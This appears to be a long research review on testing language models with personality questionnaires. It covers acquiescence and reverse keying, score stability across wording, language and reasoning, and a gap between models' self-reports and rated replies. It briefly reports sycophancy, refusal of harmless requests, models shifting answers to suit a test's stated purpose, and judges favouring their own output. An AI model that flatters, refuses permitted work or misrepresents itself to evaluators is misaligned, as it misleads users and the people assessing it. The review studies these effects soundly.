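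Assuming a single additive bias is a more serious simplification, because some respondents avoid the ends of the scale, which pulls both agreement and disagreement towards the middle. A respondent with no additive bias might average 4.2 on forward-keyed items and 1.8 on reverse-keyed ones. Pulling both means halfway to 3 gives 3.6 and 2.4, and the trait estimate drops from 4.2 to 3.6. If all models did this, the spread of their trait estimates would halve and the trait variance would fall to a quarter. Meyer and colleagues say a fuller model should include such midpoint tendencies.

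Setting the temperature to zero could make a mild preference look absolute. A model that gives "4" a probability of 0.40 and "2" a probability of 0.35 on every item will answer 4 every time. Meyer and colleagues doubt that random sampling would change much, given the size of their effects. The probability-based results support this view for consistency within scales, but the bias shares come from the single most probable answer.

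### Why sycophancy and social desirability do not explain the bias

Post-training can make assistants sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. In a questionnaire, this might appear as acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect in people is around 10%.

Meyer and colleagues reject this explanation because acquiescence should push all models in the same direction, but some of their models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a similar split on ordinary yes/no questions, with some models strongly favouring "yes" and others "no". It also describes an earlier experiment with 37,975 variations of survey-style questions about legal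 texts, in which models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency.

Social desirability cannot produce the large bias component either, because reverse keying does not expose it. A model that picks socially desirable answers gives the same ones as a respondent who really is calm, so the equation counts them as trait. Social desirability may still be part of the remaining 10 to 19%, and the strong correlations among models' traits make this likely. The method's trait variance is therefore an upper limit on how much the models differ in neuroticism itself.

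The argument against sycophancy does not rule out other effects of post-training. Developers might have pushed their models in different directions, which would also produce a two-sided bias. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help settle this, but the study included only post-trained models.

### How unreversed items distorted an audit

Researchers can also introduce a keying problem themselves. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) corrected the first version of *Plausible but Not Valid*, their earlier audit of simulated Lithuanian employees. Thirteen of the 68 survey items were reverse-keyed. The file of people's answers stored these items already reversed, but the models' answers had not been reversed.

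For the item "I usually resist new ideas", people's average answer (1.86) was close to that of OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini (1.97). But the file listed the human average in reversed form, as 4.14, so the scoring put the two more than two points apart.

Reversing the models' answers brought all 36 models that could be rescored closer to the human data, by a median of 0.093 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. It also changed their order, so the original ranking of 37 models had depended partly on how a file stored 13 items. The former leader, gpt-5.4-mini, rose from 0.714 to 0.743 but dropped to tenth place because others gained more.

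The first version also measured acquiescence with the wrong formula, the forward mean minus the reverse mean. In the equations of Meyer and colleagues, that difference estimates the trait, and the bias is calculated from the sum of the two means. A consistent respondent who averages 4.5 on forward-keyed items and 1.5 on reverse-keyed ones has a difference of 3.0 but no bias. Model P has a difference of only 0.4 despite its bias of 1.0. With the correct index and matching item directions, gpt-5.4-mini's excess acquiescence relative to people fell from 1.29 human standard deviations to 0.21.

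A third error, unrelated to keying, affected the Gaussian copula with which the audit compared the models. A Gaussian copula is a statistical method that generates artificial answers with the same frequencies and correlations as real ones, without using a language model. The scoring had left out one component for the copula and counted it as zero. Correcting this raised the copula's score from 0.688 to 0.927, or to 0.824 when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted it only to people outside the test sample. The best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813. This strengthened the original conclusion that models cannot replace human respondents, although most of the models' own scores had improved.

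### Agreeing with an item or misreading it

The corrected data also show that apparent bias can have more than one cause. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested ordinary models and 14 decision models, which return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of writing text. Solar Decide Flash agreed more than people did with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, by more than three human standard deviations in each case, as expected from a habit of agreeing. Microsoft-Decision-1 agreed slightly less than people with forward-keyed items, but its average on reverse-keyed items was 6.2 human standard deviations too high. It gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 3.86, as if the item described someone who welcomes new ideas.

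A model that misreads every reverse-keyed item will look purely biased when its answers are decomposed into trait and bias. Suppose a model has a trait level of 4.2 and answers reverse-keyed items as if they were forward-keyed. Both of its raw means are then 4.2, which gives a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of +1.2. A second model with the same misreading but a trait level of 2 would get a bias of −1. A group of such models would show a two-sided bias and a bias share of 100%, even though their answers to forward-keyed items reflected real differences. Removing items that contain "not" would not fully rule this out, since "I usually resist new ideas" is reverse-keyed but contains no negation.

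Comparing traits can help show whether a model favours high numbers or misreads items. If it favours high numbers, its bias will be positive on every trait. If it misreads items, its bias will be positive on traits where it is high, such as agreeableness, and negative on traits where it is low, such as neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues report that a model's bias was stable in direction and size, especially within one questionnaire, which suggests that the main cause in their sample was a general habit rather than misreading.

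The audit found a weaker tendency to agree among ordinary text-writing models. The median of 47 such models agreed only 0.21 human standard deviations more than people. The models typically agreed less than people with forward-keyed items and more with reverse-keyed ones, so their answers moved towards the middle of the scale. The audit is not a replication of Meyer and colleagues' study, because its models were playing particular employees, saw all the items at once and included many large commercial systems. No direct replication or published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026.

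### What a large bias leaves open

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and English. Repeated runs of one model were much more alike than runs of different models, and the researchers could identify a model from its pattern of scores and unanswered items. This shows that something about each model is stable, but a steady preference for high numbers would also make a model identifiable.

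Unanswered items can also undo the benefit of balanced keying. In the same study, models gave no valid answer to 13% of items, with rates from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If a model skips more reverse-keyed than forward-keyed items, bias no longer cancels in its average, even if the questionnaire has equal numbers of both.

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) used word ratings instead of a questionnaire to look for individual differences that bias cannot explain. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 dimensions, such as how exciting or concrete each word is, and gave each rating five times. The statistical analysis splits every rating into four parts: the rating the models share for that word, a model's general tendency to rate high or low, its deviation on that particular word, and noise. For example, rating every word one point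 higher than the other models do counts as bias, while rating "dog" higher and "tax" lower than they do counts as individual judgement.

These individual judgements made up 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly it is associated with a gender. They were also coherent across dimensions, in that a model's deviations on one dimension were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from other models' deviations. Wulff also co-wrote the study of the 56 models, so the findings that bias dominates questionnaires and that models have individual judgements come partly from the same group.

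Some of the 16.9% could still come from another response habit, such as a tendency towards extreme ratings. If the models' average ratings for two words are 3 and 7 on a nine-point scale, a model with this habit might give 2 and 8. Its average across the two words is still 5, so the analysis finds no bias and counts both deviations as individual judgement. Word ratings also don't measure personality, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether a model's deviations predict how it behaves in other tasks.

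## Does the profile survive paraphrase, a new answer format and another language?

Balanced keying stops a preference for high numbers from distorting a score, but a tester must still choose a wording, an answer format, an item order and a language. If Model M's profile changes with these choices, each profile describes the model only under one set of test conditions. People's answers also depend on them to some extent, so the most useful studies include human respondents for comparison.

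### Repeat runs

The mildest test is to give the same questionnaire again. Shao and colleagues did this five times in each language, with every item in a fresh chat and the temperature at its default. So when a model's runs resembled each other more than they resembled other models' runs, the similarity didn't come from setting the temperature to zero. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the steadiest models, and Kimi-K2 was less steady.

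Their high test-retest correlations are weaker evidence. Each correlation compares a model's answers to all the items across two runs, so any model that agrees with the kind items and rejects the cruel ones both times will get a high correlation. Most of the nine assistants answered this way, so the answers of two different models might also correlate highly.

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four models the Chinese BFI-2 100 times each. On the 1-to-5 scale, GPT-4o's conscientiousness score had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points between runs. The neuroticism score of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, had a standard deviation of 0.29.

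Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian, three times at each of several temperatures. Scores on the personality questionnaires BFI-2 and 16PF were very stable. Depression and anxiety scores varied most, and Fedorinina and colleagues note that people's symptoms are also less stable than their traits.

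Part of this contrast may come from their measure, the coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the mean. A standard deviation of 2 gives a coefficient of 4% on a scale where a model averages 50, but 40% where it averages 5. Many models report few symptoms, so tiny changes can make their symptom scores look unstable. Fedorinina and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found coefficients above 200% on some symptom scales with higher averages. Extraversion and neuroticism also varied a lot on a third personality questionnaire, the Eysenck Personality Inventory, so the contrast between traits and symptoms has exceptions.

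### Rewording the items

Wang and colleagues also had 60 people complete the BFI-2 and three reworded versions on the same day. In one version, each item described another person, and respondents rated how much they resembled that person. The researchers measured agreement with a single-measure intraclass correlation, which ignores any shift that affects all respondents equally and is 1 if the differences between respondents are the same in every version.

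People's values ranged from 0.88 to 0.93. For the models, Wang and colleagues compared only averages and variances and concluded that their answers lack consistency across wordings. The published averages are enough to calculate the same coefficient with the four models as respondents:

| Trait | 60 people | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Agreeableness | 0.88 | 0.93 |
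| Conscientiousness | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Neuroticism | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Openness | 0.93 | 0.90 |

By this measure, the differences between the models were about as stable under rewording as the differences between people. But the comparison favours the models, because each model's score is an average of 100 runs, whereas each person answered once. The sample also combines two large models with very desirable profiles (GPT-4o and one from DeepSeek) and two small ones that score much closer to the midpoint (Llama-3.1-8B and ChatGLM3-6B), and rewording would have to change the scores by a very large amount to close that gap.

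A buyer is more likely to be choosing between the two large models, and the gap between their conscientiousness scores depends on the wording. DeepSeek's model scores 0.11 points higher than GPT-4o on the original items. On the three reworded versions, the differences are 0.53, −0.02 and 0.86. Depending on the version, a buyer could conclude that the two models are about equally conscientious or that DeepSeek's is clearly ahead. On agreeableness, all four models rank in the same order in every version.

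Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used many more paraphrases in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), with 100 versions of each item in the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. They compared the spread of a model's answers across these versions with the spread from changing the item order alone. Paraphrasing increased the spread in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not significantly in the 19 smaller ones. Larger models may be more sensitive to an item's meaning, in which case some of the added spread could reflect real differences in meaning between paraphrases. The study had no human respondents, whose answers could have shown how large those differences are.

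### Instructions and answer labels

The wording of the items may matter less than the text around them. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona, the instruction, the item and the answer labels (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5). Combining these gives 625 prompts for each item and persona.

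Researchers recorded the probability a model gave each answer option and compared prompts using the Wasserstein distance. To calculate this distance, each amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of answer probabilities into the other is multiplied by the number of scale points it moves. The distance is the smallest possible total. If a model gives "3" a probability of 0.3 and "4" a probability of 0.7 under one prompt, and 0.8 and 0.2 under another, half of the probability has to move by one point, so the distance is 0.5. If all of the probability moves from "5" to "1", the distance is 4.

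Schwager and colleagues averaged this distance over all pairs of the 625 prompts. They treat averages between 0.5 and 1.0 as serious measurement error, since an equivalent prompt then shifts the answer by up to a full scale point. In almost all the models, changes to the instructions and answer labels affected answers more than paraphrasing the items did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions and Llama models to labels.

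The next step was to give each item's 625 prompts to five different personas and estimate how much of the variation came from the persona and how much from the prompt variants. The method tests whether answers from the same persona are more alike than answers in general, and makes the same comparison for each part of the prompt. For example, if the persona explains 20% of the variation and the variants explain 30%, the prompt's share of the explained variation is 30/50, or 60%. This share exceeded 50% for many BFI items, even at a model size of 14 billion parameters.

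The result depends on which personas the researchers chose. They took five from a general dataset and concede that these may contain little information about personality. Five personas ranging from a recluse to a party host would probably have explained more of the variation in extraversion. The study also had no human comparison group and no models above 14 billion parameters. One of its findings is a good reason not to equate low variation with a stable trait: Llama-3.2-1B hardly reacted to some changes, apparently because it was not processing the content at all.

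Schwager and colleagues did not test the order of the answer options. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the order substantially altered the scores of ChatGPT and Llama models, according to *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026). Reversing the options had little effect on the pattern of response bias that Meyer and colleagues found, but individual scores can change even when a bias stays equally strong.

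### Item order and conversation history

Tosato and colleagues asked the questions one after another in a single conversation, in 250 random orders, at a temperature of zero. The order could not matter if each question were asked in a fresh chat, so any effect of reordering comes from the earlier questions and answers. Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on individual questions.

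The researchers call this substantial instability. For comparison, a model that answers 5 in 90% of the orders and 4 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging over a scale also removes some of the variation. If nine items each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If an unusual first answer shifts the later ones in the same direction, so that the items correlate at 0.3, the average has a standard deviation of 0.18. Variation of either size could reverse the ranking of two similar assistants but could not hide a large difference between models.

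Larger models also gave more extreme answers, and a model that already scores close to 5 has little room to vary. Tosato and colleagues warn that the extreme answers may account for some of the larger models' steadiness.

Keeping the conversation history greatly increased the variation in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones. Both results have a *p*-value below 0.001, but a test that compares four models before and after a change cannot give a two-sided *p*-value below 0.125. The observations in the test must therefore have been something more numerous than models, probably items, so the result gives little assurance that other large models would behave the same way.

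Fedorinina and colleagues asked 15 people to complete the 11 questionnaires and then give them to the assistant they normally used. Each assistant answered in a fresh chat but with its memory features available, so its answers may have drawn on months of history. Across 40 scales, each person's scores correlated with their assistant's at between 0.44 and 0.88. This could mean that assistants take on their users' personalities, or that both score high on openness and low on physical symptoms, as most respondents would. To rule out the second explanation, the researchers would need to show that an assistant resembles its own user more than it resembles the other 14 users.

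### Reasoning before answering

Tosato and colleagues found that answers varied more, on average, when the GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models they tested wrote out their reasoning first. They had expected more consistent answers, and suggest that a model produces different justifications in different runs, which lead to different answers.

The same models often seemed more certain of each answer. The researchers measured uncertainty by perplexity, which for a single answer is 1 divided by its probability. Suppose a model without reasoning gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4. If it first writes an argument for 4, the probability of that answer may rise to 0.99, which lowers the perplexity from 1.67 to 1.01. On the next run, it may argue for 3 and give that answer an equally high probability. A high probability for an answer in one run therefore does not show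 that the model would give it again.

These comparisons used a temperature of 0.6, so chance could affect every word of the reasoning. Averaging over several runs would reduce this variation, but not the effect of a fixed instruction or set of answer labels.

### Language and unanswered items

In the study by Shao and colleagues, models tended to score higher on extraversion and lower on agreeableness, emotional stability and openness when tested in Chinese. GPT-5.4's scores changed least between languages, while those of the Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 changed more. Popa and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o's extraversion and neuroticism scores also varied significantly across languages.

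Some of the difference between languages may come from missing answers. Every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese, with overall rates of 17.2% and 9.5%. For Kimi-K2, the rates were 34.1% and 6.5%. Shao and colleagues average whichever items a model answers, so its English and Chinese scores may be based on different items. Suppose a model would answer 5 to half of a scale and 3 to the other half in either language. If it answers every item in Chinese but skips the second half in English, it scores 4.0 in Chinese and 5.0 in English without changing its answer to any item.

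Some of these gaps arose because the prompt told models to reply "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. Models replied "N/A", refused or gave an unusable answer on 27% of emotional stability items, 25% of extraversion items and 22% of conscientiousness items, but on fewer than 4% of items about dominance or sadistic impulses. A chat assistant can more easily answer an item like "I have no wish to hurt people" than one about parties.

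The published rates probably understate how often models decline, because the researchers resubmitted an item up to four times and kept the first valid answer. A model that declines an item 70% of the time would still be recorded as answering it in 83% of cases, since all five attempts would fail only 17% of the time.

Treating a refusal as a low score causes a different error. ChatGLM3-6B often refused items in one of the reworded BFI-2 versions used by Wang and colleagues, who attribute its lower scores to the refusals. Its scores fell on all five traits, so a reader who did not know about the refusals might think the model had become less agreeable and less neurotic.

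### Social desirability and the purpose of the test

People often present themselves more favourably when something depends on the result. Popa and colleagues tested whether seven models do the same by varying the stated purpose of the assessment. They used about 1,000 scenarios for each of three traits (manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy). Each scenario had two answers that indicate the trait and two that do not. In the neutral condition, they told the models that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them.

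When the prompt described an application to work at a psychological treatment centre, most models chose fewer manipulative and narcissistic answers. When it described a leadership job that involved harming employees' interests, most chose more of them. Describing a court assessment had weaker and less consistent effects. None of these prompts told the models how to answer. An instruction to appear ruthless raised manipulativeness and narcissism by more than 70 percentage points in most models.

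This shows that the stated purpose of a test can change its result, but not that the models were hiding anything. A person who fakes an answer would give a different one in private. For a model, the promise of privacy is another prompt, and the experiment gives no reason to think the answers that follow it are more genuine than the others.

Models may also give flattering answers when nothing is at stake. The Eysenck Personality Inventory has a lie scale meant to identify people who present themselves as unrealistically virtuous. Fedorinina and colleagues report raised scores on this scale for 18 of 22 models, which they attribute to training models to give safe and prosocial answers. However, their prompt began "You are a human", so a model may have been describing an idealised person. Without that instruction, a model might still score high by truthfully denying small faults that nearly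 every person has.

### How models can differ clearly and hardly at all

The strongest evidence for stable profiles comes from identifying models by their answers. Shao and colleagues trained standard classifiers on four of the five runs in both languages and tested them on the fifth. The classifiers identified the right model about 81 to 83% of the time from its answers alone, and about 84% when they also used the pattern of unanswered items, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers trained only on English runs still identified up to 78% of Chinese ones, with up to 73% in the other direction. Translation therefore changes the scores but preserves much of what distinguishes the models.

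The nine models also differed significantly on 19 of the 20 dimensions. This is compatible with the 3% figure from the study of 244 models, because that figure was a share of the total variance, which includes the gaps between traits. Suppose models average 4.6 on agreeableness and 1.4 on neuroticism, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between models on each trait and 0.1 between runs of one model. Within a trait, the variance is 0.09 between models and 0.01 between runs, so differences between models account for 90% of the variance and are easily significant. If an analyst pools the two traits, each trait's average is 1.6 from the overall mean, which adds 1.6², or 2.56, to the variance and reduces the models' share to about 3%.

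A significant difference between models is also weak evidence about other test conditions. Shao and colleagues calculated significance from up to 90 scores per dimension, ten from each model, all collected with the same prompt. The result shows that these nine models would probably differ again if the researchers repeated the test, but not that they would differ in the same way with another prompt.

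The team tried a second prompt, which mostly replaced phrases such as "You are now completing" with "Please complete the following". GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little, and some other models changed more. The second round was run about two months after the first, so model updates could have contributed to the changes. The edits were also so slight that the test is weak evidence of how the profiles would change with new answer labels or a thorough rewording.

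### Which changes affect the order of models?

Paraphrase, a new answer format and another language can each change a model's scores, but most of the studies measure how much the answers vary, not whether the models' ranking changes. The BFI-2 comparison suggests that large differences between models survive rewording and that small ones may not. Classifiers can also identify models across languages, which implies that some differences persist, but a classifier uses the whole set of answers and can recognise a model even if its rank on agreeableness changes.

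Several of the results that most undermine the idea of a stable profile apply only to small or older models. Instructions and answer labels affected answers more than the persona did in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and conversation history increased variation only in models below 50 billion. The evidence that option order matters comes from early ChatGPT and Llama models. But large commercial models from 2025 and 2026 also answered differently depending on the language and left many items unanswered, and reasoning made answers less consistent in both large and small models.

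A buyer can therefore put some trust in a large difference between two assistants' trait scores, but should want to see a small one repeated with different question wordings and answer labels. None of these studies reports such a trait-by-trait comparison for the leading models of 2026.

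## Do ratings of a model's free text match its self-report?

A model's profile could stay the same however the questionnaire is worded and still be a poor guide to how the model treats its users. Testing this requires questionnaire scores and ordinary replies from the same models. If the two disagree, however, the reason may be that the questionnaire covers behavior a chat assistant has few opportunities to show, such as being moody or starting arguments. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras addresses this objection with a questionnaire about what assistants do, such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers.

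### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras started with 12 kinds of behaviour that earlier research had found to differ between models, including flattering agreement, refusal of harmless requests, hedging and apologising. For each one he wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four possible replies each, for 300 items in total. The statements describe habits rather than feelings, as in "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for".

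In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new chat at temperature 1. No model refused more than 0.1% of the time. Refusals were far more common in the study by Shao and colleagues, whose prompt allowed "N/A" as an answer.

Contreras then used half of the runs for an exploratory factor analysis of the 240 statements. He gave each model a total weight of one, so repeated runs did not count as extra respondents, and kept the 100 statements that loaded clearly on one of five factors.

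| Factor | Statements | Cronbach's alpha | Intended meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 0.97 | Adapts to the user and engages |
| Deference | 26 | 0.97 | Stays within the request and withholds judgement |
| Guardedness | 16 | 0.94 | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests |
| Boldness | 10 | 0.93 | Is original, confident and opinionated |
| Verbosity | 19 | 0.94 | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of help |

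The other half of the runs produced nearly the same loadings, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.957. This shows that these 25 models answer consistently, but not that another 25 would produce the same factors. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, most of the structure remained, but the congruence for verbosity dropped to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

The number of factors is also uncertain. The statistical rule he had planned to use gave 19 factors, many of them defined by only a few statements. He settled on five because that solution was easier to interpret and replicated better. In the confirmatory analysis, CFI was 0.528 when each statement could load only on its own factor and 0.646 when it could load on all five. Long scales tend to lower CFI, but a version with six statements per factor reached only 0.813, still below the usual cut-offs.

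### A habit of agreeing could raise the alphas

Meyer and colleagues showed that response bias alone can give a one-sided scale a high alpha. Contreras wrote a nearly balanced set of statements, but his published scoring key shows that none of the five final scales is balanced.

The balance disappeared when the factor analysis regrouped the statements. Each statement was originally keyed relative to one of the 12 behaviours, but its final scoring direction also depends on the sign of its loading on the new factor. Agreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness or 26 deference statements now lowers the score on its scale, while agreeing with any guardedness, boldness or verbosity statement raises it. A model that answered 4 to everything would therefore score 2 on responsiveness and deference and 4 on the other three scales.

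Some statements on the same scale almost contradict each other but are scored in the same direction. Disagreeing with "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" raises the responsiveness score, and so does disagreeing with a statement that begins "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated". Similarly, a model's boldness score rises if it agrees that it adds reminders that individual situations differ, and also if it agrees that it states things plainly without qualifying language. The scoring directions come from the models' answers. Models that agreed more with one statement in such a pair also tended to agree more with the other, as Meyer and colleagues would expect if response bias affected the answers.

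Gemma 3 27B's profile shows this effect. Its responsiveness score of 1.49 was the lowest of all, which means it gave those 29 statements an average rating of 4.51. One of them is "I tend to give the shortest answer that fully addresses the user's question". But Gemma also had the highest verbosity score, 4.35, on a scale that includes the statement about providing more context than the user asked for.

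The same models also answered the BFI-44. On its extraversion scale, alpha was 0.93 for the forward-keyed items alone but 0.17 for the whole scale, which shows how much one-sided keying can matter. But alpha was 0.80 for neuroticism and 0.72 for conscientiousness, which also mix forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so bias did not dominate all the answers.

A single tendency to agree also can't explain all five new factors, because it would produce only one. It could explain why the models' responsiveness scores correlated positively with deference (0.43) and negatively with boldness (−0.63), and why deference correlated negatively with guardedness (−0.64). But the other seven correlations were all between −0.28 and 0.28, so something besides a general bias must distinguish the scales.

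Contreras acknowledges that a habit of agreeing may have inflated the alphas, but he describes only boldness and verbosity as one-sided. The problem also affects his main argument, because if the scales partly measure a tendency to give high ratings, they may fail to predict behaviour even if models can describe themselves. He has published the answers, so another researcher could remove much of the bias by subtracting each model's average rating across all 240 statements, and then repeat the comparison with behaviour.

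### Comparing the scores with 2,500 replies

For the behavioural part of the study, Contreras wrote 20 messages in the style of ordinary users, four for each factor. In one, the user asks how a crocodile differs from an alligator, and in another, the user mentions a plan to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner. Each message invites behaviour relevant to its factor without requiring it. Every model replied to every message five times, which gave 2,500 replies.

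Raters scored each reply on all five factors. For guardedness, for example, they rated how far they agreed that the AI had held back from fully engaging with the request. The survey randomly switched between this wording and its opposite, so a rater's habit of agreeing would largely cancel out. 151 people gave 906 ratings to a sample of 300 replies. Three LLM judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored the whole set, except that each skipped replies from its own developer's models.

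This table gives the correlations across the 25 models, with 95% intervals for the main comparison:

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and LLM judges | Human ratings and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | −0.11 | 0.55 |
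| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18) | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Human raters and LLM judges agreed fairly well about how the models behave, so the replies contain differences that a good questionnaire could have predicted, but the models' self-reports mostly did not predict them. Even the upper limit for the average, 0.18, is below the human benchmark of 0.3 to 0.6, although much of that benchmark comes from texts in which people talk about themselves.

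The mismatch on guardedness is the strongest evidence against the questionnaire, because human ratings were most reliable on this factor. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report was slightly less guarded than the average model's, but people rated its text 1.92 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-report was 1.98 standard deviations below average, but people rated its text slightly above average. A safety assessor who relied on the questionnaire would have underestimated how guarded both models are in free text.

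An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness. Contreras had averaged the statements on each scale without first reverse-scoring those with negative loadings, and the resulting guardedness score correlated at −0.42 with the correct one. The positive result disappeared when he fixed the mistake. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found the same kind of error in their audit of simulated employees.

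Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.71 after correction for noise, while the other four corrected correlations are between −0.18 and 0.26. But the interval for verbosity's uncorrected correlation includes zero, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would require about 50 models.

### How far can the human ratings be trusted?

The 300 replies that people rated are a small and uneven sample. A typical model's score comes from 37 ratings, and each model had between 7 and 19 different replies rated. The models were not rated on the same messages. None of Claude Haiku 4.5's seven replies, for instance, were to the messages about responsiveness or boldness. A model could look wordy because raters happened to see its answers to questions that call for long replies.

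The correction for noise is probably too small. Contreras estimated reliability by randomly splitting each model's ratings into two halves and comparing them. Two people's ratings of the same reply can end up in different halves and agree because of that particular reply rather than the model's general manner. Reliability across new messages would then be lower than his estimates of 0.31 to 0.62, and the corrected correlations would be further from zero.

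Two other results suggest that the uneven sample is not the main reason for the mismatch. When Contreras compared models only with others that had answered the same message, verbosity was again the only factor with a clear positive correlation, which averaged 0.22 and was positive for 13 of the 20 messages. The LLM judges rated every model's replies to every message, but their ratings correlated with self-report at only 0.13 on average.

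He also repeated the analysis using only the four messages written for each factor. The correlation rose to 0.35 for guardedness and fell to −0.42 for responsiveness, where an accurate self-report would produce a positive correlation. With so few replies, the responsiveness ratings had a reliability of about zero, so neither figure deserves much weight, but they do show that the choice of messages could matter. All 20 messages are short and invented, and only two follow an earlier exchange, so the results may not hold for long conversations.

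### Word counts and scenarios

Reply length can be measured by counting words, without raters. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with a model's average reply length (interval −0.23 to 0.47). Self-reported guardedness correlated more strongly with length (0.46), but one or two such results could easily appear by chance among the 30 correlations in that analysis.

Many statements on the verbosity scale concern disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, so counts of typical phrases match it more closely than length does. Self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.26 with the number of disclaimers and at 0.35 with the number of offers, and the interval for offers just excludes zero (0.01 to 0.64). Models may therefore have some ability to report this one habit.

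A similar count of refusal phrases did not work as a measure of guardedness. People tended to rate models that used more of these phrases as less guarded (a correlation of −0.42). The list included advice to consult a doctor or lawyer, which a full and helpful answer may well contain.

Self-report results also differed between question formats. Each scenario item describes a user's request, and the model chooses which of four replies it would be most likely to give. On the original 12 behaviours, the scenarios ranked models in an order unrelated to the ranking from the rated statements, with an average correlation of −0.07. A habit of agreeing is a less likely cause, because the statements for each of these behaviours were nearly balanced. Some of the gap between questionnaire and free text may therefore come from a general sensitivity to format.

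### Errors that LLM judges share

Testing a questionnaire with only LLM judges is cheap, but these judges have known biases toward longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output. Researchers usually guard against this by using several judges and checking that they agree, which catches only errors that differ between judges.

Suppose the true differences between models have a variance of 1, the error shared by all judges has a variance of 0.5, and each judge's own error has a variance of 0.6. Two judges then correlate at 1.5/2.1, or 0.71, which looks good. The average of three judges correlates with the truth at 1/√1.7, or 0.77. Adding more judges makes the average almost perfectly repeatable, but its correlation with the truth cannot exceed 1/√1.5, or 0.82.

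Self-report may contain the same error as the judges' ratings. If a questionnaire score correlates at 0.6 with the error the judges share and not at all with the true differences, it will still correlate at about 0.33 with the average of the three judges' ratings. A researcher without human ratings would take this as evidence that the questionnaire works.

The responsiveness scores may be a real example. Self-report correlated at 0.53 with the judges but only 0.18 with people, although the judges and people correlated at 0.59 with each other. If a single trait explained the correlations among all three scores, with loadings *a* for self-report, *b* for judges and *c* for people, the correlations would be *ab*, *ac* and *bc*. The product of *ab* and *bc* is *acb*², which cannot be larger than *ac* because *b*² is at most 1. Self-report should therefore correlate with human ratings at no less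 than about 0.32, the product of the other two correlations before rounding, rather than the observed 0.18.

The observed 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the difference could be due to chance. Comparing 0.53 with 0.18 directly gives a *p*-value of 0.04, which would not remain significant after correcting for testing five factors. Contreras therefore calls the pattern suggestive.

The correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings was still 0.67 after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Any bias the judges share with self-report is therefore not a preference for long or heavily formatted replies. Contreras suggests that training has given models a common idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which affects both their self-descriptions and their judgements.

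General ability is another possible explanation. Anthropic's three models had the highest self-reported responsiveness, and two fairly small open models, Gemma 3 27B and Phi 4, had the lowest. Models score responsiveness points by disagreeing with statements, some of them contradictory, so stronger models may score higher just by answering more selectively. They may also write replies that judges prefer.

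The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras interprets the difference as a sign that the judges overvalue length, but much of it may come from noise in people's ratings, which had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for that noise raises people's correlation with word count to 0.44/√0.31, or 0.79, so they may rely on length nearly as much as the judges do.

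### Text about oneself is still self-report

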